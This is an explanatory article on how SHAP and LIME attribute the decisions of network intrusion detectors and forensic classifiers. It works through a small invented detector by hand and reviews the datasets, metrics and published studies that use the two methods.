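# SHAP and LIME Explanations for Security Classifiers: Intrusion Detection, Forensics and Security Spending

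## What is a security classifier, and why explain its decisions?

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts security data, such as network connections, files or log entries, into harmless and malicious, or into types of attack. It is usually part of an intrusion detection system (IDS), software that monitors a network or a computer and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, the patterns left by known attacks. Signatures work badly against attacks nobody has catalogued, which is one reason researchers turned to models that learn from examples to distinguish normal from hostile traffic.

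The drawback of a learned classifier is that its results are hard to interpret. A signature is a rule that someone wrote and others can check, but a neural network or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) returns only a number, which doesn't show what in the data produced it. The usual remedies are two methods from the 2010s, SHAP and LIME. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula from game theory to divide the model's output among its inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one example. Both give each input a score, called its attribution. Security researchers apply both methods to intrusion detectors and to models for digital investigations, and some think the results could also help an organisation decide what protection to pay for.

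### From packets to an alert

Suppose a computer on the internet connects to a company's login server and spends twelve seconds guessing passwords. This produces a few hundred packets, small blocks of data that each carry a header (addresses, sizes, protocol) and a payload. Storing every payload is expensive and encryption hides much of the content, so network equipment commonly keeps a summary of the traffic instead.

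That summary describes a flow. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for transmitting such summaries, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass one observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these five properties are source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A router or sensor reads and timestamps the packet headers, and keeps a running record for each combination of the five. The record holds these properties along with measurements such as total bytes. Each combination covers traffic in one direction only, though many research tools join the two directions into a single row.

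The password guessing might then become a row with destination port 22, a duration of 12.4 seconds, 210 packets and 24,600 bytes sent, and 190 packets and 31,000 bytes received. Each column is a feature. The row contains no username or password. An explanation method can only divide credit among the columns that exist, so it cannot show which account the intruder was trying, which is probably what an analyst would want to know first.

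The model, already trained on many rows with known labels, takes the new row and returns a score, say 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen, the IDS raises an alert. SHAP and LIME explain the score, not the choice of threshold. Even with a good model, a poor threshold can produce more alerts than people can handle.

Those people work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives alerts and decides what to do about them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system collects and correlates alerts from many tools. Tier 1 analysts sort the alerts first, Tier 2 investigates and escalates, and Tier 3 hunts for threats that raised no alarm and does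 forensic work. Some centres filter out alerts that are very probably harmless before they reach the queue.

Security operations centres rarely publish their alert figures. One exception is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses its alert logs from 2018 to 2022, when a team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% recorded failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the alert fired correctly but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity, such as keeping an outdated program that an old system needs.

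Hand-written rules produced the alerts, so these figures do not measure the error rate of any machine-learning model. They also come from one centre with an unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues do not expect it to represent all others. Still, the benign triggers point to a limit on what an explanation can do. An attribution can show that an odd port number raised the score, but not whether the company has a good reason to use that port, because that is information the model was not given.

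Explaining alerts does not help with missed attacks, because those attacks raise no alert. Network alerts could not catch four of the eleven successful attacks in the period.

### Sorting material after the incident

A forensic classifier can be the same kind of model, used after someone knows or strongly suspects that an incident took place. It sorts the evidence an investigator has, such as copied disks, months of logs and unfamiliar programs. It might group programs into malware families, or separate log entries that belong to the intrusion from ordinary ones.

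Forensic work takes longer than detection. Staff at the Illinois centre detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations that followed took 53 days on average and were mostly done by hand. Analysts gathered logs, program files and images of whole machines, then wrote a report. Malicious material is also likely to make up a larger share of this evidence than of everyday traffic, so false alarms would be a smaller share of all alarms.

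A single mistake matters more in forensics than in a security operations center (SOC). A mistaken alert in a SOC wastes a few minutes, but a wrong label in an investigator's report can reach an insurer, a disciplinary hearing or a court, and it can implicate a specific person. The opposing side may then ask why the model put a file in a particular category, and the investigator needs an answer that holds up when an opposing expert challenges it.

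### How good is a detector?

Papers on security classifiers report a few measures, which can give very different impressions of the same model. For example, a network might have 1,000,000 connections a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
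| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all connections that the detector classifies correctly, which here is (99 + 989,901) out of 1,000,000, or 99%. A detector that never raised an alert would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%.

*Recall*, or detection rate, is the share of malicious connections that trigger an alert, here 99 out of 100. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless connections that trigger an alert, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%.

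*Precision* is the share of alerts that are real, and here it collapses: 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%. At five minutes an alert, the queue would take roughly 840 hours of work a day, nearly all of it on harmless traffic. (Many papers also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number and drops sharply when either is low.)

People often confuse the last two. In this example, ninety-nine alerts in a hundred are wrong, but "a 1% false positive rate" sounds as if only one in a hundred is. The phrase also has different meanings in different papers. Ndichu and colleagues apply it one step later, to the harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly judges malicious.

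Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. He then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would have to raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raised them on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms altogether.

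He admitted that his attack rates were assumptions, but the measurements from Illinois support the same conclusion and are, if anything, worse. Analysts also adapt, though not always well. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert and skimming by severity label, both of which leave gaps that a careful attacker can use.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at different thresholds. *AUC* is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen malicious connection a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUC compares one malicious case with one harmless case, it doesn't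 reflect how rare attacks are, and a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

### The datasets behind the numbers

Companies seldom share their own network traffic, so most researchers test on public datasets. *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense* (Chizari, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counted 96 datasets across 99 studies of AI-based cyber defence from 2019 to 2025. The most used for network intrusion were CIC-IDS2017 (14 uses), UNSW-NB15 (11) and NSL-KDD (10), which also appear often in work on explanations.

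- **NSL-KDD.** A group at the University of New Brunswick in Canada published it in 2009 as a cleaned-up version of a 1999 competition dataset, which itself came from simulated traffic on a US Air Force network. Each row describes a connection by 41 features, and the attacks fall into four families: denial of service, probing, break-ins from outside, and ordinary users who seize administrator rights.
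- **UNSW-NB15.** Nour Moustafa and Jill Slay, at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales, released it in 2015. They used a commercial traffic generator to mix ordinary activity with nine families of attack, and the result has about 2.5 million records.
- **CIC-IDS2017.** The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, also at New Brunswick, recorded five days of traffic on a test network in July 2017. Simulated users went about their work while the researchers launched attacks such as password guessing, denial of service and port scans. Each flow has roughly 80 features.

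The share of attacks in such a collection strongly affects a detector's measured precision. Nearly half the training rows in NSL-KDD are attacks. On a test set that is half malicious, the detector from the table above would reach 99% precision with no change to the model. High precision on a benchmark therefore doesn't predict what share of the alerts in an analyst's queue will be real attacks. Of the 99 studies that Chizari and colleagues reviewed, 58 also tested on only one dataset.

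### Who wants an explanation, and of what?

"Explain this alert" means different things to different people. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, notes that several such questions can arise at once for one system. For security classifiers, four parties matter most.

The model's developer wants to know whether the model has learned to recognize the attack or only a coincidental pattern in the training data. Developers use explanations to find bugs, pick features and improve the data, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). They can read raw attributions, and they usually want them for thousands of cases. Researchers call a summary of many decisions a global explanation and an account of one decision a local explanation.

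An analyst in a security operations centre (SOC) has little time to decide whether an alert is real and what to do next. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) argues that an explanation helps the team confirm an alert faster and then fix the weakness that let the intruder in. A list of feature weights may not be enough for that. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) gives the example of a security camera. An administrator can act on being told that the camera is sending an unusual number of connection requests to many destinations, but can do much less with a high normalised weight on some column.

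Investigators and courts need to know whether they can rely on the result. That depends on whether another expert would get the same explanation from the same file, and whether the explanation describes what the model actually did. Auditors and regulators have similar concerns. They want formal documentation, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns can conflict with the simplicity that everyday users want.

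A manager with a budget has to decide which security controls to pay for so that fewer attacks succeed. Controls are measures such as log review or two-factor login. *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for Industry 5.0 and Adversarial XAI* (2025), a systematic review, assigns local explanations to incident response and forensic work, and global ones to defensive strategy and the allocation of resources. Getting from a global explanation to a spending decision takes several more steps, because a ranking of features such as "bytes sent" contains no prices, no estimate of losses and no list of controls.

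All four of these people encounter SHAP and LIME, mostly because the two methods are common in the research. They predominate among the explanation techniques in the 135 studies of explainable intrusion detection that the same review covered, though rule-based explanations also have a substantial share. *DEA-IDS*, a 2026 paper on detectors for connected devices, says the practical reason is that both methods work with different kinds of model and can describe single decisions as well as the model as a whole. In August 2026, *Beyond Detection Accuracy* called their use on an IDS "already well established" and not novel in itself.

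Mohale and Obagbuwa (2025), in *A systematic review on the integration of explainable artificial intelligence*, found, somewhat differently, that rule-based and tree-based models are preferred because people can read them directly. The two reviews probably conflict less than they seem to, because a short decision tree needs no separate explainer and researchers use SHAP and LIME once they have picked a model too complicated to read. It is unclear how much of this work is used outside the laboratory, since 78 of the 135 studies relied on established benchmarks and only 23 dealt explicitly with industrial environments using data made for them.

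## How do SHAP and LIME turn a decision into feature scores?

LIME and SHAP both leave the trained classifier alone and run it again on altered versions of the row in question. From the changes in its output they build a short sum: a starting value plus one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, call any method of this shape an additive feature attribution method and write it as

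g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

M is the number of features. Each z′ is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and each φ (phi) is that feature's attribution. LIME and SHAP differ in how they define "absent" and in how much weight they give each altered row.

A small invented detector makes the difference easy to calculate by hand. It has three features: A is bytes sent, B is the number of connections the source has opened recently, and C is time-to-live, a counter in the packet header that limits how many routers a packet may pass through. Its score is

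score = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.40AB

where 1 means the observed value and 0 means an ordinary background value. A suspicious flow with all three features at their observed values scores 0.80, and the background scores 0.10. The last term is an interaction: many bytes together with many connections add 0.40 on top of what each adds alone. C is not in the formula at all.

### LIME: fit a simple model around one row

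Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the LIME explanation of a row x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's score and G is a family of models simple enough to read, in practice linear ones. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and πₓ is the weighting that defines "near". Ω penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out any explanation with more than K features. For linear explanations, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over altered copies z of the row:

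L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight drops as copies get further away. The procedure is then short:

1. Describe the row as a set of on/off switches that a person can understand.
2. Make N altered copies by turning some switches off at random.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record its score.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
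5. Pick K features, fit a linear model to the weighted copies, and report its coefficients.

For step 5, Ribeiro and colleagues chose the K features with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then set their weights with ordinary least squares. An explanation takes N runs of the classifier, regardless of the dataset's size. With 5,000 copies and a random forest of 1,000 trees, it took under three seconds on a laptop.

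LIME was first demonstrated on text and images, where turning a feature off means deleting a word or greying out a patch of pixels. A network flow has no equivalent, because every connection has some duration and some number of bytes. The LIME software for tables therefore defines "on" and "off" differently, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains for continuous features. The software splits each column of the training data into four bins with equal numbers of rows (quartiles). For each new sample, it picks one bin at random in every column, then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. A column is on if the sample landed in the same bin as the row being explained. A sample with m columns off receives the weight exp(−m / 2ν²), where ν is the kernel width.

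According to its documentation, LIME by default draws 5,000 samples, fits them by ridge regression (least squares that shrinks the coefficients slightly towards zero) and includes ten features in the explanation. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, which gives a slightly larger width.

For the password-guessing flow in the previous section, a line of LIME's output might read "bytes sent above 18,000: +0.21" (an invented figure). The score applies to the whole range of values above 18,000. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bins the row falls into. Flows of 24,600 bytes and 24 million bytes could both be in the top quartile. If their other columns also share bins, LIME gives them the same explanation apart from sampling noise,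 even if the classifier scores them very differently. This is a concern for network data, where a few transfers are often vastly larger than the rest.

LIME is also less local than its name suggests. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that binning before sampling spreads the samples over something closer to the whole dataset and that the distance weighting compensates, but with the default width it compensates little. A sample that matches the explained row in every bin has a weight of 1, and one that differs in every column still has a weight of about 0.41, however many columns there are. In a table of 80 columns, a typical sample differs in about 60, and nearly all samples have weights between 0.45 and 0.58. A default LIME explanation of one flow is therefore closer to an average over all sorts of traffic than to a description of the classifier's behavior near that flow. A user can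 set a narrower width, but then few samples have much weight and the scores are noisier.

Garreau and von Luxburg found that if the classifier is linear, LIME's scores are proportional to the classifier's coefficients, and a column that the classifier ignores gets a score of zero apart from sampling noise. But for classifiers built from decision trees, which are common in intrusion detection, LIME can produce artefacts that don't correspond to anything in the tree. Some kernel widths can also make a real effect cancel out to zero.

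### SHAP: divide the gap between two outputs

SHAP is based on a game theory problem about how to share a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee gave 52 people a version of it in which three men take a quiz and the group earns a dollar for each question its best player gets right. The men answer five, four and no questions correctly, so the group has $5 to divide.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed imagining the men joining one at a time, crediting each with what his arrival adds, and averaging over every possible order. The best player adds $5 if he joins before the second-best and $1 if he joins after, so he gets $3. The second-best adds either $4 or nothing and gets $2. The third gets nothing. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks. This is evidence that people find the rule fair in a simple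 story, but not that it helps anyone investigate an alert.

In SHAP the players are features and the winnings are the model's output. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is what i adds to that set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

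For bytes sent (A) in the invented detector, there are four such sets:

| Features already present | Share of orderings | What A adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |

The weighted average is 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.30 for B and 0 for C. The three values sum to 0.70, the difference between the flow's score of 0.80 and the background's 0.10.

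That exact match is the first of three properties that Lundberg and Lee require of an explanation. They call it *local accuracy*, meaning that the starting value plus the attributions must equal the model's output for that row. *Missingness* means that a feature marked absent gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if a revised model relies on a feature at least as heavily as before, whatever the other features are doing, the feature's attribution must not go down. Building on earlier results in game theory, they prove that the only additive explanation with all three properties is the one that uses Shapley values.

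People often cite this theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP to LIME. It is a good reason, but the attributions are unique only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be "absent". Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. That is hard to calculate because it requires knowing how the remaining features behave when those in S take these values. Most practical versions instead assume that features are independent and fill the gaps from background data, a set of reference rows. According to SHAP's documentation, its general-purpose version simulates a missing feature by substituting the values found in those rows, then averages the model's outputs. Like LIME's independent draws, this can create rows that no real network would produce.

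The choice of background can change the explanation. Suppose the reference rows for the invented detector came from a busy mail server, where the connection count is always as high as in the suspicious flow. B is then "on" in the background too, which raises the background score from 0.10 to 0.20. The detector, the flow and its score of 0.80 haven't changed, but A now gets 0.60 and B gets 0. Both explanations are correct, but the first compares the flow with ordinary traffic and the second with the mail server's traffic.

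### Why the two methods give different scores

Now take a LIME-style fit to the same detector. To keep the arithmetic exact, use all eight on/off combinations of A, B and C instead of random samples from quartiles, and halve a combination's weight for each feature that is off. The best-fitting linear model is

−0.078 + 0.467A + 0.367B + 0C

C makes no difference to the detector, so each row of this table covers two combinations, with C on and with C off:

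| Features on | Share of total weight | Detector's score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 44% | 0.80 | 0.756 |
| A only | 22% | 0.30 | 0.389 |
| B only | 22% | 0.20 | 0.289 |
| Neither | 11% | 0.10 | −0.078 |

The fit puts the suspicious flow at about 0.756, not 0.80, and gives the background a negative score. It has no term for the interaction, so it spreads the 0.40 from AB over A, B and the starting value. The share each feature gets depends on how often the other is on in the weighted samples. Here that is two thirds of the weight for both, so A gets 0.20 + 0.40 × 2/3, or 0.467, and B gets 0.10 + 0.40 × 2/3, or 0.367. If the detector had no interaction, both methods would give A 0.20 and B 0.10 and reproduce every score exactly.

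The feature scores depend on the weights. If only the combinations closest to the flow counted, A would approach 0.60 and B 0.50, which is how far the detector's score falls when only that feature returns to its background value. The fit would then reproduce the 0.80. With equal weights, A and B get 0.40 and 0.30, the same as their Shapley values, but the fit predicts 0.70. The scores match the Shapley values because the features interact only in pairs, and they would not match for a detector with a three-way interaction. LIME's default width for three columns is wider than the one used here and would give about 0.43 and 0.33. There is no single correct width, and Ribeiro and colleagues don't claim there is.

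To help a user notice a poor fit, the LIME software returns the linear model's prediction for the row and R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the linear model accounts for. In this example R² is high, about 0.91, even though the linear model misses the interaction, which is the detector's most important behaviour.

Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular set of weights makes a regression of this kind return Shapley values. For a combination with s of the M features on, the weight is

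(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. When s is 0 or M the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to pass exactly through the background score and the observed score. The weights are also symmetrical. With ten features, a combination with one feature on counts as much as a combination with nine on, and each counts 70 times as much as a combination with five. In LIME the weight only ever falls as more features are switched off. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choice of weights as heuristic and trace its failures of local accuracy or consistency to that choice. For the invented detector, their weights give 0.40, 0.30 and 0.

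### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP

Computing exact Shapley values for a flow with 80 features would mean scoring about 10²⁴ feature combinations, so practical versions of SHAP either sample the combinations or use the model's structure to shorten the calculation.

| | Needs from the model | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Only a function that returns scores | Estimate from sampled combinations | Thousands of model runs per row, multiplied by the number of background rows |
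| TreeSHAP | The trees themselves | Exact for the chosen definition of "absent" | Low; with background data it grows in step with the number of rows |
| DeepSHAP | The layers of a neural network | Approximation | A pass through the network for each background row |

**KernelSHAP** is the weighted regression just described. It works on any classifier, including one available only through a vendor's interface. By default, it samples 2,048 feature combinations plus twice the number of features, or 2,208 for a flow with 80 features. The model has to run each combination against every background row, so explaining one alert with 100 background rows takes about 220,000 predictions. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single background row or summarizing the data by clustering, which saves time but changes the baseline that the scores are measured against.

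Since version 0.47, the software's KernelSHAP has also kept only ten features by default. In a table of 80 columns, at least 70 attributions will be zero, and a reader can't tell from the output whether the detector ignored a column or the software dropped it. Older versions used a different rule, so two studies that report "KernelSHAP with default settings" may have run different procedures.

TreeSHAP covers random forests and gradient-boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed how to calculate exact Shapley values from the trees' branches in polynomial rather than exponential time. They estimated that for a medical dataset of 10,745 hospital visits and 333 features, methods that treat the model as a black box would have needed almost two days of processor time for basic explanations.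 Those methods also rely on sampling, so their scores vary randomly, whereas TreeSHAP returns the same scores every time.

It can also report interactions separately. For the invented detector, the interaction values would be 0.20 for A alone, 0.10 for B alone and 0.40 for the pair, split into two equal entries. These values recover the detector's formula, which neither the ordinary SHAP scores nor the LIME fit does. Computing interaction values for the medical dataset with a black-box method would have taken more than three years of processor time.

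Even exact SHAP scores for tree models depend on how the explainer handles absent features. The documentation for SHAP's tree explainer describes two methods. One uses background data supplied by the user, for which the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 rows. The other instead uses counts, stored in the model, of how many training rows went down each branch. The two methods can produce different scores for the same network flow.

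SHAP and LIME scores can also be in different units. For XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting library, TreeSHAP by default explains the raw output, which is the logarithm of the odds, while LIME normally explains the probability. A flow with a probability of 0.94 has a raw output of about 2.75. An attribution of +1 on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.94 only to 0.98. A table that sets default SHAP scores beside default LIME scores for an XGBoost detector therefore compares numbers on different scales, although the order of features is still worth comparing.

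DeepSHAP applies to neural networks and extends DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the difference backwards, layer by layer, to the input features. Lundberg and Lee replaced DeepLIFT's hand-picked rules for each component with Shapley values, which are easy to calculate for a component as small as one neuron. Chaining these values gives only an approximation for the whole network, since it treats the network as linear and the inputs as independent. According to the documentation for SHAP's deep explainer, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the row and its average output over the background. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) extends the idea to stacks of different models, which would suit a detector that feeds a neural network's output into a set of trees.

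### From single decisions to a global ranking

Developers and managers usually want to know which features a detector relies on overall. The standard method is to explain many rows, drop the plus and minus signs, and average each feature's scores. SHAP's *bar plot* documentation defines global importance this way, as the mean absolute SHAP value over the rows supplied. Most "top features" charts in intrusion detection papers show this kind of average.

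Averaging a feature's effect over many flows hides rare effects. If one feature moves the score of every flow by 0.02, while another adds 0.60 to ten flows in a thousand and nothing to the rest, their averages are 0.02 and 0.006. The first ranks higher, though the second may be the one that reveals the intrusion. SHAP's *heatmap plot* documentation shows how to sort by the largest absolute value instead, which would reverse the order. Lundberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of mortality risk, where several medical tests had little importance overall but a very large effect for a few people. They recommend plotting every row as a dot, so that the long tails and the direction of each effect stay visible.

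The ranking also depends on which rows go into the average. In the network from the previous section, 100 connections in a million are malicious, so a ranking over a full day's traffic almost entirely reflects how the detector scores harmless connections. The same detector may produce a different feature ranking on a benchmark where half the rows are attacks. A chart of global importance is hard to interpret without a description of its sample.

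LIME also has a global version, which Ribeiro and colleagues called SP-LIME, although *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) lists LIME as a local method only. SP-LIME explains many rows, scores each feature by the square root of its summed absolute weights, and picks a few rows that together cover the most important features without repeating each other. The user reads those explanations instead of a bar chart. An analyst might well prefer this because the examples are actual cases.

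### What a score refers to

In the invented detector, a SHAP score of 0.40 for bytes sent means that changing this feature from its background value to its observed value raises the detector's output by an average of 0.40 across the orders in which the features could be added. It doesn't mean that the volume of data made the flow an attack, or that a cap on transfers would have stopped the intruder. The zero for time-to-live means only that this detector ignores it. A better detector might use it, because an odd time-to-live can be a sign of forged packets.

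Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME's explanation of a misclassified husky highlighted the snow, which was an accurate description of the classifier but useless as a description of wolves. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing any explanations and 3 did afterwards.

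Salih and colleagues recommend reading the order of the features rather than the size of the scores. SHAP and LIME agree on that order for the invented detector, with A first, B second and C last, but the order is less reliable across models. The researchers trained four classifiers on health records from 1,500 people to recognise those who had had a heart attack. The four had similar accuracy, but SHAP ranked the ten features differently for each. Body mass index came last in two of them, seventh in another and third in the fourth. When the researchers used LIME to explain the four predictions for a single person, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two classifiers and against it in the other two.

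## What have SHAP and LIME been used for in intrusion detection?

Researchers have used SHAP and LIME in intrusion detection to explain individual alerts, find out what a detector has learned, choose a smaller set of features, and write detection rules. Writing a rule is much harder than explaining an alert, because the rule must work on traffic the detector never saw as well as describe the detector correctly. The public datasets behind most of this research are a poor guide to whether a rule will work on new traffic.

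### Explaining single alerts

Ahmed, Muhammad and Choi (2026), in *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks*, built a detector for connected devices such as sensors and used SHAP and LIME to explain its output for individual connections. The detector combines two neural networks. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal traffic, so a connection it rebuilds badly is probably unusual, and a second network sorts traffic into types of attack. Trained separately on each dataset, the detector reached 98.2% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 and 91.0% on Edge-IIoTset, which has about 2.2 million records from a network of more than ten devices, with 14 types of attack.

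For one denial-of-service flow, SHAP showed that Flow IAT Min (minimum inter-arrival time), the shortest gap between two consecutive packets, pushed the prediction strongly towards "attack". This makes sense, since a flooding tool sends packets as fast as it can. Variation in the length of the packets sent pushed the prediction the other way.

The Edge-IIoTset explanations would be less useful to an analyst because preprocessing replaced the column names with numbers. LIME's output for one harmless connection, for example, includes the condition "Encoded Feature 31 > 0.04". Ahmed and colleagues identify this feature as the volume of outbound bytes, but an analyst who sees only the alert can't know that.

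A plain random forest using all the features beat their detector on both datasets, scoring 99.9% and 98.2%. They defend their more elaborate design partly by saying it makes explanations of single decisions quick enough for analysts. That is a weak reason, because TreeSHAP explains a random forest exactly and with little computation. Their better reason is that the autoencoder might flag unlabelled attacks, though they acknowledge they did not test this properly.

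Computing time is a constraint for detectors that only KernelSHAP can handle. Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, needed about 626 seconds to explain 1,000 packets on an eight-core server. At that rate, explaining each of the 134,000 alerts that the Illinois centre received on its busiest days would take about 23 hours.

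Analysts also have different needs. In *FAIXID*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) propose a framework that selects the explanation to suit the analyst's role. They suggest that Tier 1 analysts may care most about whether a model's logic for filtering alerts is reasonable.

### Finding out what a detector has learned

Kumar and Thing examined which features four recent deep-learning detectors depend on. The detectors, Kitsune, HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD, all use autoencoders. They applied KernelSHAP and TRUSTEE, which trains a readable decision tree to imitate the whole detector. They had meant to include LIME, but its software requires a model that returns a probability for each class, and none of the four does. They argue that the omission matters little because SHAP generalises LIME. This is doubtful, since the two methods can score the same decision differently.

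Most of their results come from a recording of about 760,000 packets on a network of nine connected devices. The first 120,000 are normal, and the rest were captured during an attack by Mirai, malware that turns such devices into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one controller.

TRUSTEE's full tree for Kitsune had 133,377 nodes, too many to read. Cutting it to 19 nodes made it readable but lowered its fidelity (the share of the variation in Kitsune's output that the tree reproduces) from 0.79 to 0.70. The full trees' fidelity was −1.365 for HorusEye and 0 for HELAD, so they did no better than always guessing the detector's average output.

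To compare the two tools, Kumar and Thing took groups of at least 300 packets that follow the same path through the tree. For each group, they calculated the share of features on that path that were also among SHAP's top-ranked features. The average over three groups was 0.38 for HorusEye, 0.17 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. HELAD has no score because KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 200,000 packets and was too slow on 20,000. They concluded that the tools conflict for two of the three detectors.

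That count is unreliable. The three Kitsune groups scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.37, not the reported 0.17, so at least one figure is wrong and agreement may be as high for Kitsune as for HorusEye. HorusEye's score means little anyway, because the tree doesn't imitate HorusEye. Still, agreement was low everywhere and, for Kitsune, varied a lot between groups of packets. This is probably partly because SHAP scored the decisions within each group, while TRUSTEE looks for the features that best separate normal from malicious packets across the whole dataset.

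Both tools indicate that Kitsune relies mainly on how many packets pass between machines in a time window, and the tree also uses packet sizes. For HorusEye, SHAP's top features were measures of how much packet sizes vary. This is plausible for a botnet, but it also partly follows from Kitsune's inputs, which are all statistics about the size, number and timing of packets. For ENIDrift, SHAP's top features were "f115", "f89" and "f47". These are positions in a list of 200 numbers that the detector computes from each packet, and they mean nothing to a person.

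Developers particularly want to find *shortcuts*, features that reveal the label in one dataset but have little to do with the attack. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw traffic of CIC-IDS2017 in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* and found an example in its botnet class. Infected machines in this class try to contact their controller, which rejects about two thirds of the attempts. A rejected connection contains a reset (RST) packet and no botnet activity, but it was labelled as botnet traffic in the dataset. A random forest learned to recognise the reset packets, and its F1 score for the class was 0.60. After Engelen and colleagues repaired the flow records and relabelled the empty connections, the score rose to 0.99.

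This finding came from other measures of feature importance, not SHAP, but SHAP would have the same limitation. A high rank for reset packets doesn't show that anything is wrong. Someone who knows what a reset packet is has to look at the traffic to see why the packets are there.

Srisumrith and Sodsee (2026), in *Detecting Cybersecurity Threats by Integrating Explainable AI with SHAP Interpretability*, tried to remove contaminated features before training, meaning those that almost perfectly match the attack labels or contain information from the future. They ran automated checks on about 470,000 flows from CIC-IDS2017 and dropped 29 of the 78 features. XGBoost still reached 99.9% accuracy on the remaining 49. They then used SHAP to rank features for a random forest, and bytes per second and packets per second came near the top.

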